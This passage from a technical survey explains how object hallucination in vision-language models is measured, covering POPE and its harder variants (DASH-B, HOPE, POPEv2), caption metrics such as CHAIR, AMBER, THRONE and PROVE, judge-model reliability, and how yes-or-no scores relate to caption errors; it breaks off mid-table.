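More recent papers give similar figures for newer models. *PVFH-Bench* lists POPE accuracies of 88.84 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B and 89.11 percent for Qwen3-VL-32B. *SAVAA* (2026), which proposes a method for reducing hallucinations, tested the 8B model on all three image sources and found accuracies of 93.2 percent on the random split and 88.5 percent on the popular one. This 4.7-point difference between splits is much larger than the 0.27-point difference between the 8B and 32B models.

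A one-point difference can still matter, since it amounts to 30 questions on a single split. InternVL2.5-78B gave 112 false "yes" answers on the adversarial split, so 30 fewer would remove more than a quarter of them. But a model could gain the same point by saying "yes" to 30 more absent objects that are wrongly labeled as present. For a model with 90 percent accuracy on 3,000 questions, chance also creates a margin of error of about 1.1 points, assuming the answers are independent.

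Without running the model again, researchers could score the same saved replies with both sets of labels to see whether a model's gain depends on the wrong labels. Some researchers have switched to the corrected labels, including Chen and colleagues, who used them for the COCO questions in *Mask What Matters*. But *RVSD* (2026), another paper on reducing hallucinations, describes its POPE test without mentioning them. A reader who compares COCO scores from two papers therefore has to check the labels as well as the readout and the prompt.

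### Making absent objects harder to rule out

Correcting the labels doesn't make the questions harder. On RePOPE, many models still answer more than 90 percent of both the positive and negative questions correctly, and Neuhaus and Hein recommend adding a test with harder questions about absent objects. Researchers have tried to make questions harder by searching for misleading images, choosing misleading objects for each image, and removing objects from images.

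#### DASH-B: searching the web for misleading images

Augustin and colleagues start with an object and look for images that lead a model to report it when it is absent, whereas POPE starts with an image and picks an absent object. For each of 380 objects, the researchers had a language model write 50 descriptions of scenes that might mislead a vision-language model without containing the object. They used these descriptions to search ReLAION-5B, a very large collection of web images.

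They also ran a second search using artificial images. An image generator started from the same descriptions, and an optimisation procedure then adjusted its input to minimise

L = −log p("Yes") − log(1 − p(object detected)).

The first term is small when the vision-language model is confident that the object is present, and the second is small when a separate object detector is confident that it is absent. An image that makes both terms small is likely to cause a hallucination, and the researchers used such an image to find similar real photographs.

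In both searches, they kept a photograph only if the model said "yes" and the detector found no sign of the object. They then looked for similar photographs to check that the error recurred. In total, they found more than 950,000 images in over 19,000 groups for three models.

Some of the errors are easy to understand, such as reporting a water cannon in pictures of fireboats. More strangely, PaliGemma reported leopards in photographs of beads, possibly because "leopard beads" are a real product. POPE can't detect this error because "leopard" isn't one of COCO's 80 categories and POPE's 500 images were not chosen to cause mistakes.

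The DASH-B benchmark uses photographs that fooled both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL. Two people checked the photographs for 70 objects and kept 1,341 that did not contain the named object. The researchers added about as many images that did contain it, then tested four models that had not been used to select the images.

| Model | Accuracy on DASH-B | Absent objects rejected on DASH-B | Absent objects rejected on POPE |
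|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 68.9% | 40.9% | 97.3% |
| Ovis2-8B | 71.4% | 44.8% | 94.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 75.1% | 60.1% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.3% | 76.7% | 92.7% |

(GPT-4o-mini's figure for POPE covers only the 77.5 percent of images for which it gave a valid reply.)

PaliGemma2-3B and Ovis2-8B are among the four best models on RePOPE, yet both answered yes to more than half of the DASH-B questions about absent objects. A model that rarely says yes to absent chairs and cars in COCO photographs can therefore still make systematic mistakes with other objects or images.

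These error rates don't show how often the models hallucinate in ordinary use, because every negative image was chosen because it had fooled two other models. Most of the images found in the wider search did not fool the stronger models. On average, 18 percent fooled Qwen2-VL-72B and 11 percent fooled Llama 3.2-VL. The wording of the question also mattered for some models. PaliGemma answered "yes" to an average of 71.6 percent of its own misleading images across 11 wordings, but to only 31 percent with a wording close to one from its training.

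Augustin and colleagues trained PaliGemma on other misleading images. Its accuracy rose from 56.4 to 68.0 percent on DASH-B but fell from 87.2 to 86.4 percent on POPE, so a developer who looked only at POPE would have rejected the change.

#### HOPE: misleading objects for each image

*What Makes "Good" Distractors for Object Hallucination Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models?* (Xie, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) keeps POPE's basic design but changes the method for choosing absent objects. Its benchmark, HOPE, asks about six present and six absent objects in each of 2,000 images from Objects365, a dataset with 365 categories.

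They compared three ways of picking the absent categories. The first uses co-occurrence, much like POPE's adversarial rule. The second uses CLIP, a model that matches text with pictures, to pick categories whose names are similar to those of the objects in the image. The third picks the categories that CLIP scores as the best match for the image itself.

| Model | Precision, co-occurrence | Precision, similar names | Precision, best match for the image |
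|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 81.9% | 76.5% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 86.8% | 85.3% | 81.4% |
| InternVL3 8B | 83.7% | 80.1% | 77.0% |

The positive questions are the same in each case, so the whole drop comes from additional false "yes" answers. The figures imply that InternVL3 answered "yes" to about 24 percent of questions about absent objects, up from about 16 percent.

Xie and colleagues also report a combined setting in which InternVL3's precision falls to 60.9 percent. As with POPE-C, the drop mostly reflects a larger share of absent objects. The combined setting pools the absent objects from all three methods but keeps the same six present ones, so precision would fall even if the questions were no harder. Adding up InternVL3's false yes answers from the three separate tests gives an even lower precision, about 57 percent.

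Another version pairs an object that is in the image with a false description, such as a parked car described as moving. On COCO images, precision was between 9.0 and 23.5 points lower than on POPE's adversarial split. InternVL3's precision fell from 88.1 to 75.4 percent. Because this version tests attributes and relations, the lower precision doesn't show that the model invents more objects.

Choosing the absent object that best matches the image also risks picking one that is actually present. If the annotators missed a carrot, CLIP may rank "carrot" near the top of the absent categories because the image contains one. In RePOPE, the share of negative questions that were wrong or ambiguous was 1.6 percent in the random split and 9.5 percent in the adversarial split. Xie and colleagues describe a manual check of the false descriptions but not of the absent objects, so some of the drop in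 the table may reflect wrong labels rather than hallucination. DASH-B avoids much of this problem because people checked every negative image.

#### POPEv2: covering up the object

*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* introduced POPEv2, which pairs 500 COCO training images with copies in which a black patch covers one object. Each pair uses the same question, but the correct answer is "yes" for the original and "no" for the copy. Because many models trained on these images, the test also shows whether they repeat what they learned about a picture after its content has changed.

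| Model | Objects confirmed in the original | Covered objects rejected |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.4% | 49.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 92.8% | 66.2% |
| InternVL2-26B | 87.0% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96.2% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 94.6% | 64.2% |

Within the Qwen2-VL family, the larger models did worse, possibly because they are better at predicting what the patch hides. As in Lan and colleagues' tests with blacked-out objects, "yes" can be a reasonable answer, but the benchmark always counts it as a hallucination.

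The researchers then looked for the source of the errors inside a model. They trained simple classifiers, using only unedited images, to predict from the model's internal activity whether an object was present. On the covered images, a classifier using the last layers was right about 95 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the model's own answers. The information seems to reach the end of the network, but the final step, which turns it into words, doesn't fully use it.

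Retraining only that final step raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's rejection of covered objects from 49.0 to 84.2 percent. The published scores imply that the model also confirmed fewer real objects, down from 95.4 to about 82 percent. Part of the improvement therefore came from answering "no" more often, but the model also got better at telling real objects from covered ones, with d′ rising from about 1.7 to 1.9.

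#### Whether newer models still fail

None of these three papers tested a model released after 2025, so their error rates may not apply to current models. Related tests suggest the weakness lasted at least into the next generation of open models. For example, Qwen3-VL-32B still reported about a third of the objects that Lan and colleagues had replaced.

*PVFH-Bench* pairs easily confused objects with questions that assume something false about an object's location. On its main set, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B both scored 58.14 percent accuracy, about 31 points below their POPE scores. The set has only 258 questions, but the resulting margin of error of around six points is far too small to explain the gap. The false assumptions probably account for part of it, since POPE's questions contain none.

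### Easy questions and consistent answers

The strongest commercial models of late 2026 have a different problem with easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models from leading providers, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, on 544 prompts that most people can answer easily. Some prompts contain only text, while others include an image. One asks how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them.

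The prompts come in families of four, each with an original question and three close variants. Five models from the first half of 2026 each tried every candidate original question four times, and only questions that produced at least one error qualified. This removed questions that all five models answered reliably, so the results, like those on DASH-B, reflect performance on known weak spots rather than in typical use.

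On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the prompts correctly. When Kelly and colleagues gave credit only if a model answered every variant in a family correctly on repeated tries, the average fell to 85.8 percent. The best model reached 92.4 percent. In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

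These five models got the answers right at least some of the time in every family, so they had the necessary ability but didn't use it consistently. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers across the benchmark, and more reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

Humanity's First Exam doesn't test object hallucination, and its results can't be converted into a POPE score. But POPE also averages over individual answers, which hides how errors are spread across images. If a model answered 95 percent of POPE's questions correctly and its errors were independent, it would get all six questions right for only about 74 percent of the images. That share would be higher if the errors were concentrated in a few difficult images, so two models with the same accuracy could differ considerably in how many images they get entirely right.

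## How free-form descriptions are scored

A yes-or-no reply contains one claim, and the tester chose it in advance. A description can contain dozens of claims, and someone has to find them before checking them. A caption test has five steps:

1. The tester gives the model an image and a prompt.
2. The model writes a description.
3. A program or another model extracts the claims from the text.
4. The same program or model compares each claim with the ground truth.
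5. A formula combines the results into a score.

The score depends on choices made at every step. CHAIR, the oldest of these metrics, uses the simplest option at most steps, and most newer metrics are attempts to fix one or two of its steps.

### CHAIR: counting the objects in a caption

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) extracts only one kind of claim, that a certain object is in the image. Rohrbach and colleagues' program splits a caption into words, changes plurals to singulars and looks up each word in a list of synonyms for COCO's 80 objects. "Player", for example, counts as a person. A rule for two-word names stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog.

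The ground truth combines COCO's object labels with the objects that people mentioned in their captions for the same image. COCO's annotators only outlined dining tables, but people also use "table" for coffee tables and side tables, so a model that correctly mentioned a coffee table could be counted as hallucinating if only the labels were used. Human captions alone leave out many objects. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source by itself made hallucination rates too high.

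CHAIR has two versions, one for objects and one for captions (the "s" stands for sentence, since captions in 2018 were usually one sentence long):

CHAIRi = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

Lower scores are better for both metrics. The caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" mentions a person, a cell phone and a bench. The photograph has no bench, so CHAIRi is 1/3, or 0.33, and CHAIRs is 1. The earlier description of the dog on the couch mentions a dog, a couch, a table, a cup and a remote control. Only the remote control is false, so CHAIRi is 1/5, or 0.2, but CHAIRs is still 1. For the two captions together, CHAIRi is 2/8, or 0.25. Calling the brown dog white would not change either score, because CHAIR ignores attributes and relations.

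Between 7.4 and 17.7 percent of the captions from the systems tested in 2018 contained a hallucinated object. Training a system to get a higher CIDEr score, which measures similarity to human captions, often raised this share. For one system, TopDown, it rose from 8.4 to 13.6 percent.

### Where word matching fails

CHAIR matches words against a list of synonyms without accounting for how they are used. Kaul and colleagues note that it counts "toilet seat" as a chair because "seat" is listed as a synonym for "chair". For their photograph of bananas in a fruit shop, the model wrote that the display was an inviting sight for shoppers. CHAIR recorded a hallucinated person, although the sentence doesn't claim that any shoppers are in the picture.

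The fixed list also hides hallucinations, because CHAIR ignores any invented object outside COCO's 80 categories, such as a window.

Neither formula penalises omissions, which is a more basic problem. Kaul and colleagues describe a model that writes "A natural scene" for every image except one, where it correctly mentions a single object. Its CHAIRi is 0/1, a perfect score. Rohrbach and colleagues had a reason to leave omissions out, since a caption is only expected to summarise an image. That reason is much weaker when the prompt asks for a detailed description.

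### The effect of the prompt and the length

In 2023, Li and colleagues asked five models for both "a short caption" and "a brief description". The scores of four models differed considerably between the two prompts. In each cell below, the first number is for the short caption and the second is for the brief description.

| Model | CHAIRi | CHAIRs | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 14.8 → 30.2 | 25.4 → 76.8 | 35.8 → 98.5 |
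| LLaVA | 10.5 → 18.8 | 32.7 → 62.7 | 64.3 → 90.7 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 11.1 → 18.2 | 15.0 → 36.2 | 11.6 → 45.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 6.7 → 9.2 | 9.5 → 31.5 | 24.7 → 116.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 2.6 → 2.5 | 3.7 → 3.4 | 8.5 → 7.5 |

CHAIRs rose partly because longer captions have more chances to contain an error. If 5 percent of mentioned objects are false and errors are independent, 14 percent of captions with three objects will contain at least one false object, compared with 40 percent of captions with ten. MiniGPT-4 roughly fits this pattern. Its captions became almost five times as long and its CHAIRs more than tripled, but its CHAIRi rose by only 2.5 points.

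mPLUG-Owl's CHAIRi doubled, and arithmetic doesn't explain the increase. A larger share of the objects it mentioned were false, so its captions did get worse. Much of the instability that Li and colleagues attribute to the metric came from changes in the text that the models wrote. Their criticism applies better to rankings, since LLaVA had a lower CHAIRi than MultiModal-GPT with the first instruction and a higher one with the second. InstructBLIP ranked first both times, but its captions were a fraction of the usual length. When *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) used instructions that made InstructBLIP write long captions, the model's hallucinations increased about tenfold.

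Researchers haven't settled on one set-up. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) limits each description to 140 tokens, while *Not Blind but Silenced* allows 512 and words the prompt differently. *VIGOR* (2026) reports results at both 64 and 512 tokens. A low limit cuts off the end of a long description, along with any nonexistent objects it mentions there, so CHAIR scores from different papers are rarely comparable.

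### AMBER: adding coverage

AMBER, the benchmark whose yes-or-no questions cover properties and relations, also has a caption test that measures omissions. The model is given the prompt "Describe this image." A standard language toolkit extracts the nouns from its caption, and only those that match a list of all objects annotated in AMBER are kept. This removes words such as "picture" and "side", but it also removes any invented object that isn't on the list.

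Let R be the set of objects left from a description, A the objects that annotators listed for the image, and H the absent objects that annotators thought a model might imagine. Wang and colleagues calculate four numbers for each description:

CHAIR = 1 − |R ∩ A| / |R|

Cover = |R ∩ A| / |A|

Hal = 1 if CHAIR is above 0, and 0 otherwise

Cog = |R ∩ H| / |R|

Suppose the annotators of the dog photograph listed a dog, couch, table, cup, wall and floor, and named a remote control and a cat as objects a model would be likely to invent. The description with the remote control mentions five objects, four of them real, so CHAIR is 0.2, Cover is 4/6 or 0.67, Hal is 1 and Cog is 0.2. If the model had written only "A dog is lying on a couch", the three error metrics would all be 0, but Cover would fall to 0.33.

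Wang and colleagues then average each metric over all descriptions, whereas the original CHAIRi divides the total number of hallucinated objects by the total number mentioned. If one description has one hallucinated object out of two and another has one out of ten, AMBER's average is 30 percent and the original formula gives 17 percent.

Cog measures how often a model invents something that the annotators predicted, although Wang and colleagues intended it to show whether a model's hallucinations resemble those of people. Dividing Cog by CHAIR gives the approximate share of invented objects that were on the annotators' list. This share is about 83 percent for MiniGPT-4 and 23 percent for CogVLM, another open model. AMBER's yes-or-no questions about absent objects come from the same list, so they would miss most of the objects that CogVLM invents.

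#### The combined score

AMBER also combines the caption test with the yes-or-no test:

AMBER Score = ½ × (1 − CHAIR + F1)

The F1 score here uses "no" as the positive class, unlike POPE's, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 0. The table shows results, multiplied by 100, for five of the nine models that Wang and colleagues tested.

| Model | CHAIR | Cover | Hal | Yes-or-no F1 | AMBER Score |
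|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 4.6 | 67.1 | 30.7 | 87.4 | 91.4 |
| Qwen-VL | 5.5 | 49.4 | 23.6 | 84.9 | 89.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.8 | 51.0 | 36.4 | 74.7 | 83.5 |
| CogVLM | 5.6 | 57.2 | 23.6 | 72.3 | 83.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 13.6 | 63.0 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 75.6 |

The AMBER Score formula gives CHAIR and F1 equal weight, but F1 has far more influence on the ranking because it varies by more than 68 points across the nine models, while CHAIR varies by 17. Ranking the models by F1 alone gives the same order as ranking them by AMBER Score. CogVLM's captions were better than LLaVA-1.5's on all the caption metrics, yet LLaVA-1.5 has a slightly higher combined score. The formula also omits Cover, so a model could raise its AMBER Score by describing less. The separate caption metrics are therefore a better guide to caption quality than the combined score.

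The results for GPT-4V and Qwen-VL show why more than one metric is necessary. A smaller share of the objects GPT-4V mentioned were not in the image, but more of its descriptions contained at least one such object, probably because it mentioned more objects than Qwen-VL did.

### Dropping the fixed list of objects

Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations*, introduced OpenCHAIR, which has no fixed list of objects. They had a language model write captions that mention many kinds of objects, then had an image generator draw a picture for each caption. The model under test describes the picture, and a language model compares the objects in its description with the original caption. According to the paper's project page, they generated 5,000 captions. The page also lists the objects that OpenCHAIR adds to COCO's, including sunflowers, harmonicas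 and submarines.

The language model classifies each object as real, hallucinated or uncertain. *AdaIAT* (2026), which used 2,000 OpenCHAIR images to test a method for reducing hallucinations, gives the formula:

OpenCHAIR = hallucinated objects / (hallucinated objects + real objects)

Scoring excludes objects whose presence in the picture is uncertain. This is sensible because a picture generated from a caption may include a bench that the caption doesn't mention, or lack an object that it does. However, a description full of uncertain objects can still get a good score.

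*ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) is another open-vocabulary metric, but it uses real photographs. It uses a language model to extract objects from the caption, then pairs them with objects from human captions and an object detector so that the total similarity in meaning is as high as possible. An object without a close match is a likely hallucination. ALOHa correctly identified 13.6 percent more hallucinated objects than CHAIR even on COCO images, and 30.8 percent more on nocaps, which has many objects outside COCO's categories.

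### THRONE: asking language models about the description

THRONE, the caption benchmark by Kaul and colleagues, keeps COCO's 80 categories but uses a language model instead of word matching to check descriptions. The model under test writes a detailed description of each of 5,000 images. The language model then reads each description, without seeing the image, and answers whether each of the 80 objects is present according to the text. For the dog photograph, it should answer "yes" for the remote control, and comparing this answer with COCO's labels reveals the hallucination. For the fruit shop, it should answer "no" for a person, since the shoppers are hypothetical.

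A single judge model can make mistakes or change its answer when the question is worded differently, so Kaul and colleagues use three versions of FLAN-T5, an open language model, with 250 million, 780 million and 3 billion parameters. Each answers three questions about every object: whether it is in the image, whether the text implies that it is, and whether the text explicitly mentions that it is. This gives nine answers for each object in each description, or 3.6 million in total. An object counts as claimed if all nine answers are "yes" and as not claimed if all nine are "no". THRONE ignores all other cases.

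Kaul and colleagues treat the three questions as equivalent, but they differ slightly. A description of heavy traffic implies that there are cars without naming one, so a careful judge would answer "yes" to the second question and "no" to the third. The unanimity rule would then exclude the cars from the score. The strict rule has little effect on rankings, however, since the results with a simple majority, or with eight matching answers out of nine, correlated above 0.99 with the unanimous results.

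THRONE calculates precision (the share of claimed objects that are present) and recall (the share of present objects that the description claims) separately for each category and then averages them, so that common objects such as people don't dominate. It combines the two averages with a version of F1 that favours precision:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

This weighting can decide which of two models scores higher. InstructBLIP had a precision of 77.2 and a recall of 71.9, while LLaVA-1.3 had 79.9 and 65.3. InstructBLIP scores higher on ordinary F1 (74.5 to 71.9), but LLaVA-1.3 scores slightly higher on F0.5 (76.5 to 76.1). Which ranking is better depends on how much worse a false object is than a missing one, and that varies with how the description is used.

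To check the method, Kaul and colleagues had people judge a sample of descriptions in place of the models. They estimate that 96 percent of the hallucinations THRONE reports are real, compared with 91 percent for CHAIR. Most of THRONE's false alarms came from COCO's definitions, such as a "TV" category that includes computer monitors. The comparison covers only COCO's categories, so it doesn't show how many other invented objects either metric misses.

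### Judges that grade replies or claims

The metrics described so far check only objects. To catch a wrong colour, count or position, many benchmarks ask a large language model to grade the description.

MMHal-Bench, a widely used example, has 96 handwritten questions covering eight types of hallucination, according to Chen and colleagues. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*, GPT-4o scores each reply from 0 to 6. With only 96 questions, a standard deviation of 2 points would give the average score a margin of error of about 0.4 points.

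A judge can also lack the information it needs. In *Trust but Verify*, Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) show a case from MMHal-Bench in which a model was asked how many people it saw and answered that there were four (two adults and two children). The reference labels contained the number four but no ages, so GPT-4, the judge, treated the correct extra detail as false and scored the reply very low.

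Other metrics split the text into small claims and check each one. "A brown dog is lying on a red couch" contains at least four: there is a dog, the dog is brown, it is lying on a couch, and the couch is red. If the couch is blue, the sentence scores three out of four instead of failing as a whole.

*Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning* (2024) compares three metrics of this kind. FActScore checks the claims against a reference caption, so true details that the caption omits can count as errors. FaithScore checks them against the image alone, so it depends on how well the judge reads images. The paper's own metric gives GPT-4o both the image and a very detailed human caption, and its scores agreed with human ratings more closely than the other two metrics' scores did. The paper measures coverage separately, because a short description can contain only true claims and still omit much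 of the image.

#### How well judges find errors

A judge that checks claims against an image is a vision-language model and can misread the image too. *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. People marked about 104,300 sentences as correct or incorrect. Some came from ten models' descriptions of photographs, and the rest were about pictures made by several image generators. Other models then scored each sentence from 0 to 100 for how well it matched the image.

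The table gives the probability, in percent, that a judge scored a randomly chosen correct sentence above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 50. Each column covers a different model's descriptions, and ShareGPT is the weakest model shown.

| Judge | ShareGPT | Llama 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2 | 83.0 | 80.7 | 75.8 | 54.2 |
| GPT-5 | 85.4 | 78.4 | 72.3 | 69.8 | 60.4 |
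| Llama 4 (400B) | 81.1 | 64.7 | 71.9 | 65.1 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o | 75.8 | 63.9 | 58.2 | 55.9 | 58.9 |

All four judges did much better on ShareGPT's descriptions than on those of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Stronger models make subtler mistakes, such as getting a small detail wrong in an otherwise accurate sentence. A benchmark that uses a model as judge will therefore miss a larger share of the best models' errors, and it may exaggerate how much newer models have improved.

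Judges also tend to favour their own descriptions. When judging GPT-4o's descriptions, GPT-4o scored 58.2 and Llama 4 scored 71.9, a much larger gap than on ShareGPT's. Gemini 3 Pro's 54.2 on its own text is weaker evidence, because every other judge also did badly on those descriptions. Saito and colleagues also found that judges gave higher scores to sentences from the beginning of a description, even though they received each sentence separately, with no indication of its position. The judges were especially poor at spotting errors in counts and in the direction something faces.

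A judge may give a false sentence a low score for the wrong reason. In *GAVEL*, Gao, Hashimoto and Saito (2026) asked models to explain what was wrong with a sentence and draw a box around the relevant part of the image. GPT-5 gave its own explanations a score of 70 out of 100, but only 34.1 percent of its boxes met the loosest standard, which required the overlap with the annotators' box to be at least 30 percent of the total area the two boxes covered.

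### PROVE: checking replies against a scene graph

Prabhu and colleagues built PROVE to avoid relying on a judge's overall impression. They ask models open-ended questions about particular parts of an image, such as what condition some cargo carts are in, and break each reply into facts.

The benchmark uses 5,000 photographs with human captions that average 136 words. A language model converted each caption into a scene graph, a structured list of objects, properties and relations, with about 41 entries per image. GPT-4o then wrote questions and answers for each graph, along with a short program for each question that looks up the answer in the graph. Prabhu and colleagues discarded a question if its program failed or returned a different answer from GPT-4o's, then removed about half of the rest for problems such as ambiguity, which left 10,600 questions. In a sample of 170, people judged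 98.2 percent of the answers correct.

PROVE turns the model's reply and the reference answer into lists of facts and calculates two scores:

helpfulness = reference facts that the reply contains / all reference facts

truthfulness = facts in the reply that the scene graph or the image supports / all facts in the reply

Facts already stated in the question don't count toward helpfulness. Suppose a model is asked how many puppies are in a picture and replies that there are four labradoodle puppies. The reply contains the reference fact, that there are four, so helpfulness is 100 percent. The breed is also in the scene graph, so the extra detail doesn't lower truthfulness, which is 100 percent too.

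The program converts each fact into a vector and counts two facts as a match if their similarity is above 0.75, so the wording can differ. A separate model checks facts in the reply against the image, because no caption covers everything. Both steps can let errors through. In one published example, LLaVA-1.5 gave the time on a pocket watch as 12:00 when the correct answer was 8:30, yet the reply scored 74.7 for helpfulness and 77.3 for truthfulness. This is probably because sentences about the time on a watch have similar vectors whatever the time is.

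PROVE still agreed with people better than ordinary judge models. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.81 for helpfulness and 0.57 for truthfulness, while the best of three judge models reached 0.58 and 0.32. On average, it overestimated truthfulness by 11 percent. Without the image check, it underestimated truthfulness by 15 percent, and the correlation fell to 0.39.

| Model | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
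|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.9 | 85.7 |
| InternVL2-26B | 54.6 | 82.2 |
| InternVL2-2B | 52.2 | 83.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.5 | 87.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 45.7 | 82.8 |

Prabhu and colleagues conclude that models face a trade-off between helpfulness and truthfulness. LLaVA-1.5 fits this pattern, with replies that are less detailed but more often true than those of the larger InternVL2. But across all 12 models, the correlation between the two scores was 0.1, whereas a general trade-off would make it clearly negative. The results better support the claim that gains in helpfulness don't bring gains in truthfulness. The truthfulness scores also span only about five points, a small range for a metric that correlates moderately with human ratings.

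### Saying more and saying false things

A given model's longer descriptions usually contain more false claims than its shorter ones. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) summarises a 2025 finding by Lee and colleagues that a model relies more on its own text and less on the image as its caption grows. Descriptions also tend to start with the obvious objects, such as a dog or a couch, so a model that keeps writing has to describe smaller and less certain things.

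A method can therefore lower CHAIR by making a model write less. According to *ReflectCAP* (2026), many methods for reducing hallucinations make descriptions more accurate without a comparable gain in coverage. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* cites a 2025 result by Jung and colleagues that such methods gain precision on CHAIR but lose recall, and concludes that researchers can change either number by changing how much the model writes. Judge models can create the opposite problem because they tend to give longer answers higher scores.

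A model that becomes more cautious mentions fewer false objects and fewer real ones, without getting better at identifying what is in the image. This resembles response bias in yes-or-no tests.

A better model can cover more of what is in an image and also hallucinate less. GPT-4V had the highest coverage and the lowest CHAIR score of the nine models in AMBER's original test. LLaVA-1.5 also improved on both measures when Kaul and colleagues retrained it to list objects first. With extra training data from COCO's labels alone, its precision on THRONE rose from 69.9 to 87.2 and its recall from 56.4 to 76.6. Because recall rose too, the model clearly didn't gain precision by saying less. The gains might be smaller on other images, since the test images also came from COCO.

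Researchers need to compare methods at the same coverage or length to separate real improvement from caution. *Attention Reallocation* (2025) adjusts its method until its F1 for mentioned objects matches that of the best competing method, and then compares CHAIR. *VIGOR* compares captions under the same token limits, which is a weaker control because a model can fill 64 tokens with adjectives instead of objects. It tested two diffusion language models, which can fill in the words of a caption in different orders, and its method lowered CHAIRs by an average of 6.5 points for both.

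Many results still lack this control. *SAKED* (2026) reports AMBER's CHAIR as 3.7 for both Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, and 5.5 for LLaVA-1.5. The share of descriptions with a hallucination was 16.1 percent for Qwen2.5-VL, 14.5 percent for InternVL3 and 22.4 percent for LLaVA-1.5. The results table omits Cover, so readers can't tell whether the newer models score better only because they mention fewer objects. In AMBER's original test, LLaVA-1.5 had a CHAIR of 7.8, and 36.4 percent of its descriptions contained a hallucination. On both measures, LLaVA-1.5's scores differ more between the two papers than they differ from the newer models' scores in *SAKED*.

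The human labels in *HalDec-Bench* show more directly how recent commercial models perform, and they cover every kind of error. ShareGPT made a mistake in about 26.6 percent of its sentences. For the strongest models the figure was about 6.5 percent, which Saito and colleagues attribute to GPT-5 in one passage and to Gemini 3 in another. At that rate, if errors were independent, 49 percent of ten-sentence descriptions would contain at least one error, compared with 18 percent of three-sentence descriptions.

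## Whether yes-or-no scores predict errors in descriptions

A POPE score helps predict how much of a model's photo descriptions will be false only if models that answer yes-or-no questions well also write accurate descriptions. They may not, because POPE and caption evaluations measure different error rates, and published comparisons disagree about how closely those rates are related.

### Two error rates

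A closed question about an absent object tests how often the model says "yes" given that the object is absent. CHAIRi, the caption metric that counts false objects, measures how often an object is absent given that the model mentioned it. With a vertical bar for "given that", the two rates are:

closed-question error = P(model says yes | object is absent)

caption error = P(object is absent | model mentions it)

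Suppose an image contains three of COCO's 80 categories, and a model wrongly answers "yes" to 5 percent of questions about absent objects. Asked about all 77 absent categories, it would give an average of 3.85 false "yes" answers. Suppose also that the model's descriptions mention, on average, 2.4 of the three present objects and 0.24 absent ones. Its caption error is then 0.24 / 2.64, or 9.1 percent.

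The model accepts 5 percent of absent objects when asked about them, but its description mentions only 0.24 of the 77 absent objects, or about 0.3 percent. It is therefore 16 times more likely to accept an absent object when asked than to mention it unprompted, even though the error rate reported for descriptions is higher, at 9.1 percent.

The caption error depends on two quantities that POPE doesn't measure. If m is the chance that a description mentions any one absent object, and c is the coverage, then

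caption error = 77m / (77m + 3c).

In the example, m is 0.0031 and c is 0.8. The table shows how either error rate can change while the other stays the same.

| Model | Absent objects accepted when asked | True objects mentioned | False objects mentioned | Caption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 2.4 | 0.24 | 9.1% |
| Better at closed questions | 2.5% | 2.4 | 0.24 | 9.1% |
| Writes more | 5% | 2.5 | 0.50 | 16.7% |

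The second model has learned to reject absent objects that it never mentioned in its captions. The third adds a sentence or two about the less obvious parts of the scene, and most of the objects it adds are not in the image. A POPE score can predict caption errors only if the absent objects that a model accepts when asked tend to be ones it also mentions unprompted.

### Comparing the rankings of different models

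Kaul and colleagues ranked 11 models on POPE and on THRONE, their benchmark for detailed descriptions. They compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.2 between THRONE and POPE, and 0.4 between THRONE and POPE-C, the version of POPE that asks about every category.

The higher figure for POPE-C suggests that some of the disagreement comes from POPE's choice of questions. That choice also affects scores for descriptions. When Kaul and colleagues checked the descriptions only for a POPE-style selection of objects, the main THRONE score rose by an average of 10.9 points.

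With only eleven models, the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, running from roughly −0.45 to 0.71 for the first correlation and from −0.26 to 0.81 for the second. The data therefore rule out a near-perfect match between the rankings, but not a fairly strong one. They also don't support the description in the paper's abstract of the two kinds of hallucination as "often anti-correlated", since both correlations are positive.

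The stronger wording seems to come from three pairs of models in which one is the successor of the other. Kaul and colleagues report that the successors generally did better on POPE but slightly worse on THRONE. Judging by the model names, these are the pairs, with their main THRONE scores on two sets of images:

| Older and newer model | THRONE on COCO | THRONE on Objects365 |
|---|---|---|
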